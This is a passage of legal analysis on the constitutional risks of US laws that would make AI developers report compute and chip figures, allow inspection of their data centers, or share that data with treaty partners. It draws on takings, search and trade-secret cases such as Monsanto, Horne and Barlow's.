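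Passing on data BIS had already collected under section 705 would be legally riskier. BIS promised confidentiality for its surveys, as the law did for Monsanto's data between 1972 and 1978. The government could reply that the promise was never absolute, because section 705 has a national defense exception. Judge Bea used similar reasoning in *Stolfi* when he agreed with the majority that the drug makers' property claim failed. He reasoned that they couldn't reasonably expect complete protection, because Oregon law had long let the state reveal trade secrets in the public interest.

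Advance notice may not be enough if the company gets nothing in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered it important that Monsanto had received a license to sell pesticides. The government had made raisin growers surrender part of their crop and argued that they had accepted this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling raisins is not a special benefit the government can trade for property. An AI developer would argue that training a model is more like selling raisins, while officials would compare it to selling a dangerous pesticide. Congress would strengthen its position by giving companies something of value, such as a license for large clusters or easier exports to treaty members.

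Companies could also cite *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to report their ingredients, which the state could then publish. The judges in the majority thought that publication would destroy the recipes' value as trade secrets and that the state offered too little in return. Sharing chip counts would do much less harm, because the counts don't reveal how to build a competing model and the recipient would have to keep them secret.

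AI companies would also have to show that a disclosure law would make them reveal an actual trade secret. Judge Bernal rejected xAI's request partly because it had not shown this. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes the company's property claim as too abstract. A developer that had announced the size of its data center could not later claim that figure as a secret.

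If a company won, it would usually get money rather than an order stopping the transfer. In *Monsanto*, the Court refused to block the pesticide law because the company could seek compensation from the government afterwards. Compensation would probably be small for a closed list of chip counts and training totals, but it could be very large for a leaked training method. Congress could use the CWC Implementation Act's separate procedure for leaks by treaty officials as a starting point for an AI version.

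### Which power carries the most legal risk

Under a carefully written statute, requiring developers to report facts would carry the least constitutional risk, inspecting data centers somewhat more, and sharing the data with another government the most. Courts have upheld requirements to report facts to regulators for decades, and *Barlow's* sets out how officials can inspect with a warrant. But no leading case decides whether the government must compensate a company for giving its secrets to a rival state in confidence.

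If the government lost in court, the consequences would depend on the claim. A company that defeated a reporting duty on First Amendment grounds could stop reporting, and one that won a Fourth Amendment case could keep inspectors out until they obtained a proper warrant. A company that won a property claim over a transfer would normally be paid while the transfer continued. The government might therefore accept a higher risk of losing on the property claim than on the other two.

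If the Supreme Court ruled in *O'Day* that all compulsory reports need strict scrutiny, collection would become the riskiest power, because the government would have to justify every question it asked. A broad decision for xAI would have a similar effect within the Ninth Circuit, where many leading developers are based. If the Court instead adopted the approach in *Full Value Advisors*, factual reporting requirements would be very secure.

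*O'Day* could also affect the government's power to pass on the data it collects. The drug makers ask whether companies in heavily regulated industries can reasonably expect protection for their trade secrets. If the justices held that advance notice defeats most such claims to protection, sharing a short list of facts might become less risky than inspecting the site. If they required the government to offer a real benefit in return, as *Horne* suggests, Congress would have to pay companies or give them something else they wanted.

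Inspection would carry less legal risk if a court accepted AI development as a closely regulated industry, though only a detailed licensing law is likely to persuade a court to do so. It would carry more if the Supreme Court treated continuous monitors as searches that need a new warrant for each period of use. Overruling *Missouri v. Holland* would change the ranking least, because Congress could still rely on its commerce power for all three.
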